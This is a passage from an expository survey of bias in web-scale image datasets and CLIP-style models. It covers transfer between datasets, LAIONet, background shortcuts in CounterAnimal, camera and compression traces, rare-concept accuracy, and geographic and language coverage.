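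Training on DataComp transfers better to YFCC than the reverse. Training on YFCC instead of DataComp raised the loss on DataComp by 0.90, whereas training on DataComp instead of YFCC raised the loss on YFCC by 0.46. One plausible reason is that YFCC has few product pictures and logos, while DataComp has at least some ordinary scenes.

Liu and He's figures suggest, roughly, that how easily these datasets can be told apart is a weak guide to how well they transfer. Define the transfer penalty as the extra loss from training on the wrong dataset, averaged over the six directions within each group of three. YFCC, CC and ImageNet are the easiest group to separate, at 92.7% accuracy, but their penalty is 0.28, while YFCC, CC and DataComp have a penalty of 0.37 at 84.7% accuracy. Across all 20 groups, the correlation between accuracy and penalty is about 0.44, but it falls to about 0.17 without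 the group of CC, DataComp and LAION, which is low on both. These figures are crude because the groups overlap and a group's accuracy drops whenever two of its members look alike.

The combined set had the lowest average loss, 1.87, and Liu and He suggest that combining datasets may be a simple way to reduce bias. The combined set was not the best for any single test set, which resembles the compromise that Nguyen and colleagues found when they mixed web sources. On YFCC it did no better than ImageNet alone. The comparison of averages favours the combined set because it included images from all six test sources, while each of the other networks was trained on only one. To find out whether combining datasets helps with a new source, researchers would have to leave one source out of the mixture and test on it.

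### What the loss shows about recognition

A higher MoCo loss means that a network is worse at matching altered versions of a dataset's pictures, but not necessarily worse at recognising what they show. A network may need to detect small details of lettering or packaging to match two crops of a product photograph among many similar photographs. A network trained on landscapes might miss these details and still tell a shoe from a kettle.

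The size of the gap also depends heavily on the training task. Liu and He repeated the experiment with masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of an image. With MoCo v3, the worst training set gave a loss on YFCC 32% higher than training on YFCC itself did. With the autoencoder, the loss was only 2% higher. Percentages of two different losses are not strictly comparable, but the contrast is large enough to show that the task matters. A more direct test of recognition would be to freeze the six networks, fit a linear classifier to each with the same labelled images, and compare their accuracy.

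### ImageNet and a counterpart drawn from LAION

Shirali and Hardt did measure recognition, by building a new version of ImageNet from LAION's captions:

1. They searched 400 million image-text pairs for the names of ImageNet's categories, which left 21 million.
2. They kept a pair only if its text was also close in meaning to the category's name and dictionary definition, to exclude cases such as the puma brand.
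3. They removed images that matched several categories, unsafe images, and images in which the category's name was visible as text.

The result, LAIONet, has 822,000 images in 915 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Models trained on ImageNet were 5 to 12 percentage points less accurate on it than on ImageNet's own test images. For zero-shot CLIP, the difference was only 2%.

The same pair of datasets caused a substantial loss for one kind of model and hardly any for another. A distance between datasets cannot predict both outcomes, because it does not depend on the model or on what else the model has learned.

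However, CLIP had an advantage here. LAION includes only pairs that a CLIP model scored as good matches, and Shirali and Hardt used CLIP's text encoder to choose captions, so some images that CLIP would get wrong were probably excluded. When they chose the captions with a different text encoder, ImageNet models lost even more, 10 to 15 points, so their loss does not depend on choosing captions with CLIP. Mislabelled images may account for part of the loss, although Shirali and Hardt inspected examples by hand and judged that they mostly matched the intended meaning.

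Shirali and Hardt attribute the loss mainly to LAIONet's greater variety. In almost two thirds of the categories, LAIONet's images resemble each other less than ImageNet's do, and ImageNet models did worst in the categories where this difference was greatest. They trace the difference to how the images were chosen. ImageNet's annotators looked at each candidate picture, so they could favour typical examples. LAIONet's images were selected by their captions, which contain much less information than the pictures and so leave less room for such a preference.

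ImageNetV2 provides some independent support, because it comes in versions with different levels of annotator agreement. On average, 93% of annotators had accepted each image in the strictest version and 73% in the loosest. The loosest version was about as varied as LAIONet, and stricter versions were closer to ImageNet. This fits the explanation well, although the images that annotators disagree about may simply be harder or mislabelled.

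The study also advises dataset builders who want variety to select images by a short text rather than by looking at the images. This reduces one source of selection bias, but it doesn't help with pictures that nobody takes, uploads or captions.

### What an unbiased dataset would be a sample of

Shirali and Hardt describe the ideal as drawing from *p*(*X* | *Y* = *y*), the distribution of images *X* for a given category *y*. This requires a population of images to draw from. They treat LAIONet's category frequencies as natural "on the web and likely worldwide". The worldwide claim is doubtful, because the number of captioned pictures of an object depends on who sells it, photographs it and writes about it, as well as on how common it is.

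A dataset could be meant to represent every image on the public web, every photograph people take, or everything people see in a day. For a particular product, the relevant population would be the images its users submit. An unbiased sample of one of these populations would be a biased sample of the others. Weddings, for example, are far more common in photo albums than in daily life.

The choice of population also affects the scores. When Shirali and Hardt weighted each category by its frequency in LAIONet instead of equally, the accuracy of ImageNet models fell by another 5 to 10 points. The models and images were the same, but the new score was meant to describe a different population.

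Dataset classification cannot say which population is right, but it does show that YFCC, CC and DataComp can't all represent the same one faithfully. Total variation obeys the triangle inequality, so for any population *R*,

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\le\mathrm{TV}(P,R)+\mathrm{TV}(Q,R).$$

The three datasets are on average at least 0.77 apart, so their average distance from *R* must be at least half of that, or about 0.38, whatever population *R* is. On average, at least 38% of a dataset would have to change for it to become a faithful sample of that population. Image size and other processing may account for part of this figure. The minimum is about 25% when calculated from the captions alone.

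This is the firmest conclusion about dataset bias that the 84.7% supports. It gives only a minimum for the bias. No dataset classification score, high or low, could give a maximum, because datasets that resemble each other may all be far from *R*.

A training set can be useful without being a faithful sample, though. Hanneke and Kpotufe construct cases in which a model learns faster from source data than from the same amount of target data, for instance because more of the source examples lie close to the boundary between the classes. A faithful sample of what people see would consist largely of walls, floors and screens, with hardly any examples of rarer things such as lions. CLIP's developers deliberately departed from the web's proportions by capping the number of image-text pairs per search term. Test sets do need to be representative, because an accuracy score is an average over some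 population, and it indicates how well a model will work in use only if that population resembles the images the model will be given.

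## Shortcuts that models learn from web images

A training set can do harm if it pairs an object with something incidental more often than the real world does. Choi and Lim (2025) found in *ConceptScope* that about 75% of ImageNet's pictures of leatherback turtles show them on a beach and only 15% underwater, although the animals spend most of their lives at sea. A network trained on these pictures can get most of them right by detecting sand, a shortcut that may fail when the turtle is swimming.

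Networks learn shortcuts because training reduces error regardless of which cues the network uses. In pictures of turtles on beaches, the sand is easier to learn than the turtle because sand looks much the same everywhere, while a turtle looks different from every angle. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which networks relied on a simple cue even when a more complex one was more informative. Training with captions doesn't remove the problem, because the beach also helps CLIP match a turtle picture with its caption.

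A shortcut does no harm as long as new images follow the same pattern as the training images. To find out whether web data teaches models harmful shortcuts, researchers have to test the models on images that break the pattern and see whether accuracy falls.

### Animals on unusual backgrounds

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, did this with a test called CounterAnimal:

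1. They collected the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, choosing animals that are also ImageNet categories.
2. They removed unclear pictures by hand and labelled the background of the rest, for example as water, snow or grass.
3. They had a CLIP model trained on 400 million LAION images classify the photographs, with all 1,000 ImageNet categories as possible answers. They kept the animals for which its accuracy differed by more than 5% between backgrounds.
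4. For each animal, the background with the highest accuracy became the "easy" group and the one with the lowest became the "hard" group.

The dataset contains 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs of 45 animals. The CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass, and 87.8% of vultures against the sky but 41.8% in trees.

| Model | Training data | Easy (%) | Hard (%) | Drop (points) |
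|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 (chose the groups) | LAION, 400 million | 67.1 | 37.0 | 30.2 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | LAION, 400 million | 73.1 | 52.2 | 20.9 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | LAION, 2 billion | 73.2 | 53.2 | 20.0 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | OpenAI, 400 million | 73.1 | 56.6 | 16.5 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | LAION, 2 billion | 82.2 | 66.3 | 16.0 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 |
| CLIP, ViT-bigG/14 | LAION, 2 billion | 87.6 | 77.0 | 10.6 |
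| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 81.4 | 66.1 | 15.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet labels | 85.0 | 75.0 | 10.0 |

(ViT stands for vision transformer. B, L and bigG are increasing sizes, and the last number is the width in pixels of the patches into which the network cuts an image.)

Every CLIP model did worse on the hard group. ImageNet models of the same design lost less accuracy than the CLIP models did, the opposite of the result on the 2021 tests. Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet models are more robust to the shortcuts in this test.

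### How the choice of photographs affects the comparison

The hard group consists of backgrounds on which a CLIP model failed, so any model that makes different mistakes has an advantage. ImageNet-A has the reverse problem, because its images had fooled a ResNet-50. Wang and colleagues chose the groups this way to find CLIP's weaknesses. They also built a reverse test, in which they chose the groups using the failures of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

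| Model | Drop when CLIP chose (points) | Drop when the ResNet-50 chose (points) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-B/32, 2 billion LAION images | 24.2 | 19.7 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/32 | 15.5 | 22.9 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16, 2 billion LAION images | 20.0 | 16.5 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 10.0 | 18.4 |

The ranking of the models reverses depending on which model was used to choose the photographs. The reversal is clearer in odds, which allow for the ImageNet models' higher accuracy. On CounterAnimal, unusual backgrounds reduced the odds of a correct answer to 42% of their value on common backgrounds for the ViT-B/16 trained on LAION, and to 53% for the one trained on ImageNet. On the mirror-image test, the odds fell to 50% for the LAION model and 35% for the ImageNet model. CounterAnimal is therefore good evidence that CLIP has learned shortcuts, but not that it relies on backgrounds more than ImageNet models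 do.

Wang and colleagues kept only animals with a clear gap, so the average drop is a poor guide to the drop for a typical animal. The 30-point drop for the model used to choose the groups also depends on the wording of the prompt. It shrank to 23.5 points when OpenAI's 80 prompt templates replaced the single one used to choose the groups.

Still, the pattern fits the shortcut explanation. Wang and colleagues searched LAION-5B for the animals' names and counted backgrounds among the 100 closest images. The easy background was more common for 36 of 44 animals. Polar bears, for example, appeared on snow 17 times and on grass once. Many of the counts are tiny, however, such as one flamingo on water and none against the sky.

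*Waterbirds*, a test that doesn't depend on CLIP's mistakes, gives a similar result. It shows the same birds in front of water and land. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's CLIP correctly identified waterbirds 88.3% of the time on water but 70.1% on land. Its accuracy on landbirds fell from 99.1% on land to 90.5% on water.

*From What to How* (2025) found that CLIP resisted misleading visual cues better than linear classifiers did. But the test images included 50 artefacts already known from ImageNet, which may favour CLIP. The paper also found CLIP much weaker on ambiguous names, such as "crane" for a bird or a machine, and on images containing text.

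### Whether the background causes the errors

Photographs with different backgrounds often differ in other ways. A flamingo against the sky is probably flying, while one on water is probably standing. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, therefore tried to trace individual errors to the background. They hid one group of similar patches at a time from a CLIP model and measured how much the picture's similarity to the predicted label fell. They counted an error as background-driven if the patches that mattered most lay mainly outside the animal.

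The model misclassified 32.1% of CounterAnimal's easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. Only 6.2% of the errors on easy photographs and 7.3% of those on hard ones were background-driven, while about 60% were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. If these figures are taken at face value, background-driven errors explain about a tenth of the difference in error rate between the two groups.

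That estimate is probably too low, because the method counts only errors, and the background also produces correct answers. In one of Agarwal and colleagues' examples, the model recognises a water ouzel mainly by the surrounding water. If the bird is on dry ground, the model may confuse it with a similar bird, and the method then counts the error as a confusion between species.

Agarwal and colleagues also used an image-editing program to place objects from 33 ImageNet categories in 20 kinds of background. The CLIP model's accuracy fell by 23.8 points on average. The drop ranged from almost nothing for a few categories to more than 50 points for others, so dependence on backgrounds seems to vary greatly between objects. Some of the drop may come from the editing itself, which can distort an object or leave artefacts.

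Making the object smaller lowered accuracy further. A large CLIP model trained on DataComp fell from 62.2% to 32.6%, and the share of its errors caused by the background rose from 15.7% to 30.2%.

### More data, larger models and filtering

More images from the same source hardly helped. Going from 400 million to 2 billion LAION images reduced the drop on CounterAnimal from 20.9 to 20.0 points for ViT-B/16 and from 17.6 to 16.0 for ViT-L/14. This would be expected if the larger sample pairs animals with the same backgrounds, such as polar bears with snow.

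On the same data, the accuracy drop fell from 20.0 points for ViT-B/16 to 10.6 for the larger ViT-bigG/14, but most of that improvement reflects higher accuracy in general. Wang and colleagues report that larger models still do better when they measure effective robustness. The benefit is small in terms of odds, with the largest model keeping 47% of its odds of a correct answer and ViT-B/16 keeping 42%. Agarwal and colleagues found that even for the largest LAION model, a third of the errors on shrunken objects were driven by the background.

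Both teams recommend filtered data. On CounterAnimal, the ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp-1B lost 9.4 points, while the one trained on LAION lost 16.0. But DataComp's filter selected images close to ImageNet's, and all the animals in the test are ImageNet categories, so the filter may have helped with these animals in particular. Agarwal and colleagues' results are mixed. On shrunken objects, the background-driven share was about 30% for both the large DataComp and OpenAI models, and a DataComp model with coarse patches had the highest share of all 18 models, at 50.7%.

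Wang and colleagues also argue mathematically that CLIP's loss does not prevent shortcuts. They use nearly the same simplified model from which Xue and colleagues derived an advantage for contrastive training, but make the background more conspicuous. If the background itself hardly varies, the model's accuracy on pictures with a misleading background is at most about

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sigma^2+2-2\mu p}{\sigma(1+\sigma^2)}\right).$$

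Here σ² is still the animal's variance, *p* is still the share of matching backgrounds, and μ is the strength of the background relative to the animal. Wang and colleagues prove this limit for μ of at least (σ² + 2)/2. With σ = 1 and *p* close to 1, the limit is 50% at μ = 1.5 and 31% at μ = 2. At μ = 1, the same expression gives 69%, the figure from Xue and colleagues' analysis. The two results are compatible, and which one applies depends on the background's relative strength.

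Fine-tuning can create a shortcut that pretraining did not. Wang and colleagues made pictures of nine kinds of object and gave each kind its own background colour 80% of the time. Changing the colours barely affected zero-shot CLIP (ViT-B/16), whose score fell from 73.1% to 71.2%. After fine-tuning on these pictures with CLIP's loss, it scored 97.9% with the familiar colours and 21.0% with new ones. Ordinary training on labels gave 94.8% and 1.3%.

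### Traces of compression and cameras

In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) looked for cues that, unlike backgrounds, people can barely see, such as JPEG compression strength or camera type. They used linear probes to predict these properties from the features of 47 image encoders.

Models trained on captions, such as CLIP, generally revealed the most. The best of them exceeded 80% accuracy on compression, sharpening and resizing, where guessing would score 17%, 33% and 33%. To test whether the models could identify a camera's maker, Ramos and colleagues covered the central 95% of each photograph so that its subject would provide few clues. All the caption-trained models picked the right maker out of nine more than 20% of the time, and some more than 30%, compared with 11% for guessing.

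An encoder can hold this information without using it to recognise objects. To test whether encoders do use it, Ramos and colleagues classified each test image by its most similar labelled images, under two conditions. In the first, only the labelled images of the correct category had the same compression as the test image. In the second, only those of the other categories did. The accuracy of many caption-trained models changed considerably between the two conditions, even though the content of the pictures was the same.

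These arrangements are extreme. When the researchers assigned compression at random, accuracy was usually only slightly lower than when all images had the same compression. The compression trace seriously reduces accuracy only when it correlates with the categories.

They found a similar effect with cameras. They photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with another, usually older, digital camera. Given one photograph, an encoder had to find the other photograph of the same subject in a collection. One model was almost perfect when the wrong candidates came from a different type of camera than the given photograph, but it succeeded less than 85% of the time when they came from the same type, because the shared camera made them look more similar to it.

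### How camera settings become linked to content

Stojnić and colleagues found that camera traces in web images vary with the subject, so a model can use them as a shortcut. In LAION, photographs with captions about football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land, and pictures of birds differ from pictures of kitchens in exposure time.

They measured such links with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for unrelated categories to 1 for the strongest possible link. One makes a table with a row for each topic and a column for each camera setting, and compares the number of images *O* in each cell with the number *E* expected if topic and setting were unrelated:

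$$V=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n\,\min(r-1,\,c-1)}\sum\frac{(O-E)^2}{E}}.$$

The table has *r* rows, *c* columns and *n* images. Suppose there are 100 bird and 100 kitchen pictures, and 75 of the bird pictures but only 25 of the kitchen pictures have a short exposure. If exposure were unrelated to category, each cell would contain 50 images. Each actual count differs from that by 25, which gives *V* = 0.5. If 60 bird pictures and 40 kitchen pictures had a short exposure instead, *V* would be 0.2.

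To test whether the link causes the sensitivity, Stojnić and colleagues first created an artificial link in ImageNet. They assigned each category one of 22 JPEG settings and applied it to a chosen share of the category's images, with random settings for the rest. *V* was roughly equal to that share. As it rose, the trained networks became better at identifying compression settings, and their recognition suffered more from compression. With strong links, accuracy fell on ordinary test images but rose on test images compressed according to the same scheme, as expected if the networks used compression as a shortcut. The networks also became better at identifying resizing and camera maker, which the experiment had not linked to the categories.

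The experiment with web data used the roughly 40 million LAION images that still carry camera settings in their files. Stojnić and colleagues sorted the captions into 6,238 topics and drew three subsets of 6.4 million images:

| Subset | How they chose the images | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger link | Only the 40 most frequent topics for each combination of camera settings | 0.396 |
| Natural link | At random | 0.255 |
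| Weaker link | Equal numbers from each topic for each combination of settings | 0.166 |

They trained a CLIP model on each subset and used the paired photographs to measure the disturbance, |*R*ₛₐₘₑ − *R*ₒₜₕₑᵣ|. *R*ₛₐₘₑ is the share of partners a model finds when the wrong candidates come from the same type of camera as the given photograph, and *R*ₒₜₕₑᵣ is the share it finds when they come from the other type. A model with scores of 85% and 95% has a disturbance of 10 percentage points, and a model unaffected by camera type has a disturbance of zero.

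Across three network designs, the subset with the stronger link consistently produced more disturbance than the random sample, and the subset with the weaker link usually produced less. Models trained on the weaker-link subset were also the best at recognising ImageNet categories, and those trained on the stronger-link subset were the worst.

This is direct evidence that CLIP models learn a regularity of web data as a shortcut. However, the subsets also differ in their mix of topics, which may explain part of the difference in recognition. Only about 2% of the images in that LAION collection have camera settings, so the natural link may be weaker or stronger in the rest.

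### Remedies

Stojnić and colleagues tested two ways to reduce sensitivity to the traces. One is to randomly apply colour jitter, blur and greyscale conversion to the training images, so that fine pixel patterns become unreliable cues. Ramos and colleagues had already found that similar changes make CLIP models trained on YFCC less sensitive to image processing.

The other remedy is applied to a model that has already been trained. A linear classifier first learns to predict JPEG compression from the model's features. A corrective linear layer then learns to change the features so that the classifier fails, while keeping them close to the originals. These two steps alternate ten times. The table shows both remedies on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

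| Remedy | Recognition accuracy (%) | Disturbance from compression (points) | From resizing (points) | From camera type (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2 | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Altered training images | 77.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Corrective layer | 77.2 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Both | 76.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

Each remedy lowered this network's accuracy by about one point. On already released models, including CLIP and SigLIP, the corrective layer reduced sensitivity without lowering recognition accuracy, and sometimes raised it slightly. The layer was trained only on compression, but it also made the models less sensitive to resizing and to the camera used.

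Altering the training images also raised the ResNet-50's accuracy from 34.5% to 37.7% on ImageNet-R and from 26.4% to 30.0% on ImageNet-Sketch. These gains may come from weaker shortcuts, but training on greyscale images also better prepares a network for black-and-white sketches. The corrective layer is stronger evidence that weakening shortcuts helps, because it involves no greyscale training. It improved many models' accuracy on these tests, especially that of the most sensitive models, but sometimes lowered the accuracy of less sensitive ones such as DINOv2.

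Removing the traces hurts performance in at least one application, detecting AI-generated images. Networks trained with strong links between compression and category were better at this task, probably because it depends on fine pixel patterns.

The corrective layer would be harder to apply to backgrounds than to compression. It is easy to compress the same photograph in six ways and label the results automatically, but much harder to get a real photograph of a polar bear on grass. Editing programs can produce such pictures, but they may add traces of their own.

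## Rare concepts and under-represented places in web data

CLIP can fail on a familiar object in an unfamiliar place, such as a polar bear on grass. It can also fail because its training data include very few examples of an object, or only examples of the kinds found in richer countries. These gaps matter most for the third meaning of "solved", that web data cover the world in which people use the models.

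### Concept frequency and accuracy

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, measured how CLIP's accuracy on a concept varies with the number of training examples that show it. They counted the examples in four steps:

1. They took 4,029 concepts, including objects, scenes and activities, from 27 existing test sets.
2. They searched the training captions for each concept's name.
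3. They ran a tagging program that marked which of the concepts each training image showed.
4. They counted an image-caption pair only if both the image and the caption matched the concept.

A concept had to appear in both the caption and the image to count, because captions often fail to describe the picture. In 36% of YFCC pairs and 5% of LAION pairs, the caption and the image shared no concept.

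The table gives average zero-shot accuracy for one network design (ViT-B/16), by the number of matching pairs in its training data. I calculated the last column from the four before it.

| Training data | None found (%) | 1–10 (%) | 10–100 (%) | 100–1,000 (%) | 1,000–10,000 (%) | Gain per tenfold rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual 12M | 16.5 | 25.6 | 32.1 | 45.7 | 57.1 | 10.5 |
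| YFCC, 15 million | 20.8 | 25.1 | 29.7 | 38.7 | 46.0 | 7.0 |
| LAION, 400 million | 51.8 | 52.1 | 57.1 | 61.3 | 70.7 | 6.2 |

Accuracy rises by roughly the same amount each time the number of examples *n* is multiplied by ten, a log-linear relation:

$$\mathrm{accuracy}(n)\approx a+b\log_{10}n.$$

For the LAION model, *b* is about 6.2 points, so a concept with 1,000 examples scores about 6 points higher than one with 100, a difference of 900 examples. The next 6 points correspond to another 9,000 examples. A one-point difference corresponds to 45% more examples, and a 20-point difference to about 1,700 times as many.

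The relation held after Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million LAION images most similar to the test images. It also held for a model trained entirely on computer-generated images and captions. They conclude that CLIP's training data contained most of the concepts in the tests, so its success is not "zero-shot" generalisation. The worry about domain contamination therefore applies to the subjects of the test images as well as their style.

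The relation compares different concepts, though, so it doesn't show what would happen if one added examples of a particular concept. Rare concepts may also be harder to recognise, as a species of finch is harder to recognise than a bird. The table suggests that examples of other things help too. On concepts with only 10 to 100 matching pairs, the LAION model scored 57%, while the YFCC model scored 30%. The LAION model scored 52% even on concepts with no matching pairs, although some of those were probably in the data, because the researchers set the tagging program to avoid false matches even if it missed true ones.

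More than two thirds of the concepts were extremely rare relative to the size of the datasets. The datasets also tended to lack the same concepts. Concept frequencies in YFCC and Conceptual 12M correlated at 0.97, even though a network can easily tell the two apart. Combining web datasets may therefore do little to improve coverage of the rarest concepts.

### A test made of rare concepts

Udandarao and colleagues also built a test called "Let It Wag!" from 290 of the rarest concepts, such as eggnog, the worm snake and the tropical kingbird. It has 130,000 images, which they downloaded from the web and checked by hand. They used only images from after January 2023 to reduce overlap with the training data.

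| Training data | Network | ImageNet (%) | Rare concepts (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 400 million | ViT-L/14 | 75.5 | 45.3 | 30.2 |
| LAION, 400 million | ViT-L/14 | 72.7 | 46.6 | 26.2 |
| LAION, 2 billion | ViT-L/14 | 75.3 | 51.0 | 24.2 |
| MetaCLIP, 400 million | ViT-L/14 | 76.2 | 52.8 | 23.4 |
| DataComp-1B | ViT-L/14 | 79.2 | 63.0 | 16.2 |
| DataComp with a learned filter | ViT-H/14 | 83.4 | 71.9 | 11.5 |

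All 40 models did worse on the rare concepts. The paper's text gives the largest gap as 20 points, but its full results include gaps of up to 37 points. The gap is generally smaller for the better models, so progress on ImageNet carries over to these concepts.

MetaCLIP, trained on data deliberately balanced to even out concept frequencies, did better than OpenAI's model with the same number of pairs and nearly the same ImageNet accuracy. This suggests rebalancing may help, though the two datasets differ in other ways.

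Rarity probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because many of the 290 concepts are bird species or aircraft models, which are easy to confuse with one another. The test may also miss the worst gaps, because every concept in it came from an existing benchmark, and objects that no benchmark includes could be rarer still.

### Why uneven data harm CLIP less than other models

"Long-tailed" data have a few very common categories and many rare ones, and an ordinary classifier trained on them tends to favour the common categories. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* found that CLIP's accuracy on an ImageNet category depends less on how common the category is in the training data than an ordinary classifier's does, and that this dependence weakens as the training set grows.

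The study's main proposed explanation is how CLIP trains. An ordinary classifier compares each picture with all 1,000 categories at every step, so rare categories always compete with common ones. CLIP compares each picture only with the captions in the current batch. In the study's experiments on ImageNet-Captions, a batch of 1,024 pairs covered about 600 categories, so a rare category competed with only some of the common ones.

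To test this explanation, the researchers trained an ordinary classifier to choose among a random subset of categories at each step. It then showed about as little bias toward common categories as a CLIP model trained on simple template captions. Subsets of about 100 categories worked best.

The study also credits descriptive captions, larger datasets and the many concepts outside ImageNet's list. But when the number of images stayed the same, LAION's more uneven category frequencies made models more biased towards common categories.

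CLIP can sometimes recognise categories it has barely seen. A search of a 15-million-pair subset of YFCC found fewer than ten examples each of 29 ImageNet categories. A CLIP model trained on that subset scored at least 50% on 12 of them, and 48% on the kuvasz, a dog breed for which no examples were found. But it scored 0% on one category and 6% on another, and the search may have missed some pictures.

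The two studies are compatible. Both found that accuracy is lower on average for rare categories, though frequency can be a poor guide to accuracy on any single category. CLIP handles uneven data better than an ordinary classifier does, but it may still have learned the rare categories poorly.

### Household objects around the world

Web data can include many pictures of a common object but few of the form it takes in a particular place. Researchers can test for this with two photo collections. Dollar Street shows everyday items in homes at different income levels, and GeoDE shows 40 kinds of object from six world regions. Both use photographs taken for the collection, so they don't depend on what people chose to post online.

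Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023), in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, tested 98 models on both collections. For each collection, they fitted a straight line to the models' accuracy on it against their ImageNet accuracy, and used the slope as a rate of progress.

| Test | Points gained per point gained on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 1.18 |
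| ImageNet-Sketch | 1.37 |
| ObjectNet | 1.46 |
| ImageNet-R | 1.50 |
| Dollar Street | 0.53 |

A model that was 10 points better on ImageNet was about 15 points better on ObjectNet but only 5 points better on Dollar Street. CLIP's large gains on the standard robustness tests are a poor guide to how much better it recognises things in people's homes.

Accuracy also differs between regions, which the averages don't show. The best CLIP model was 17.0 points more accurate on Dollar Street photographs from Europe than on those from Africa, while ResNets had an average gap of 14.5 points. On GeoDE, the corresponding gaps were 6.5 and 5.0 points. Richards and colleagues report that the Dollar Street gap more than tripled between their weakest and best models, because accuracy rose almost twice as fast on European photographs as on African ones. Some of that growth is arithmetic, since a model that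 gets nearly everything wrong can't have a large gap. But the gaps were still large in the best models, and increasing model size or training data didn't reduce them.

Dollar Street scores are low partly because researchers have to match the dataset's topics to ImageNet's categories, and the matches are loose and sometimes overlap. This makes the overall accuracy hard to interpret, but it is less likely to explain why the same model does much better on some regions than on others.

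### What English-only training leaves out

CLIP's developers used English captions, and many later teams did the same. To measure the effect of this choice, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024), in *No Filter*, trained the same network on three versions of WebLI, Google's private collection of web images paired with captions. One version kept only the pairs with English captions, another kept all pairs in their original languages, and the third kept all pairs but translated the captions into English. They trained each model on 10 billion examples, counting repeats.

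| Zero-shot test | English pairs only (%) | All pairs, original captions (%) | All pairs, translated captions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
| Landmarks worldwide | 43.8 | 46.2 | 49.5 |
| Dollar Street | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| GeoDE | 91.8 | 92.0 | 92.8 |
| MaRVL (concepts chosen by speakers of five languages) | 68.3 | 69.1 | 70.0 |

The English-only model was the best on ImageNet and the worst on every other test in the table. Anyone choosing training data by ImageNet accuracy would have chosen English-only data. The model fell furthest behind on landmarks. For example, it labelled the Milad Tower in Tehran as Toronto's CN Tower, while the model trained on all languages got it right.

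The comparison with translated captions is the most useful because both models use only English text. Differences between their results therefore come from the images and what the captions describe, apart from any translation errors.

On Dollar Street, the English-only model recognised 29.9% of objects from the poorest homes and 62.4% from the richest, a gap of 32.5 points. For the model trained with the translated pairs, the gap was 27.4 points. Filtering out other languages widens the gap, but most of it remains without the filter. Web pages in every language may show few objects from very poor homes.

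Pouget and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict the country where a photograph was taken, using only 25 images per country from GeoDE. Its accuracy was 23.2% with features from the English-only model and 37.1% with features from the model trained on the original captions. They propose this accuracy as a measure of cultural diversity. I think it is weaker evidence of coverage than object recognition is, because a model could distinguish countries by their wall sockets or typical cameras and still fail to recognise a stove.

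### Training on 100 billion pairs

If rare objects and places are somewhere on the web, a much larger sample should include more of them. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), a different team from the Wang and colleagues who made CounterAnimal, tested this at Google DeepMind in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*. They collected 100 billion image-text pairs with almost no filtering and drew random subsets of 1 billion and 10 billion. Each model trained on 100 billion examples, counting repeats, so training on the smallest subset used each pair about 100 times. The table shows the accuracy of their largest model.

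| Test | 1 billion pairs (%) | 10 billion (%) | 100 billion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 74.4 | 75.1 |
| Landmarks worldwide | 51.9 | 59.9 | 61.2 |
| Objects in Dollar Street | 50.0 | 51.4 | 52.6 |
| Objects in GeoDE | 94.0 | 95.1 | 95.2 |
| Location of Dollar Street photos | 35.4 | 40.9 | 46.3 |
| Country of GeoDE photos | 43.1 | 49.8 | 52.4 |

Increasing the data from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs made no statistically significant difference on the standard tests (*p* = 0.9), but it significantly improved results on the tests of cultural diversity (*p* = 0.002). Wang and colleagues conclude that data on this scale are vital for inclusive models.

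The model's larger gains were in guessing where photographs were taken. It improved by 0.1 to 1.3 points at recognising what they show, hardly more than the 0.7 points it gained on ImageNet.

The paper says that the larger dataset also reduced differences in accuracy between groups. This is true of the regions in GeoDE, where the largest model's gap fell from 3.0 to 2.7 points between 10 billion and 100 billion pairs. On Dollar Street, however, a hundredfold increase in web images did not reliably narrow the gap between income levels. The largest model's gap was 32.2, 33.0 and 32.1 points for the three dataset sizes, while the smallest model's fell from 32.5 to 29.0 and the middle one's rose slightly.

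These results also give reason not to treat the log-linear relation as a forecast. A random sample ten times as large contains about ten times as many pictures of every concept, so the relation would suggest a gain of 6 points or more. Landmark accuracy rose by 8 points from 1 billion to 10 billion pairs, but by only 1.3 from 10 billion to 100 billion. One reason may be that total training stayed the same, so the models were trained on more varied pictures of each concept, but no more often.

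More data helped less common languages more than widespread ones. Telugu makes up 0.036% of the 100-billion-pair collection, or about 36 million pairs. Maori makes up 0.001%, or about a million pairs, and a 10-billion-pair sample would contain only about 100,000 Maori pairs.

### What filters remove

The CLIP filters used to build datasets such as LAION and DataComp remove some of this variety before training. They discard pictures of objects that CLIP doesn't recognise, and a filter trained on English can give an accurate Telugu caption a low score because it can't process Telugu.

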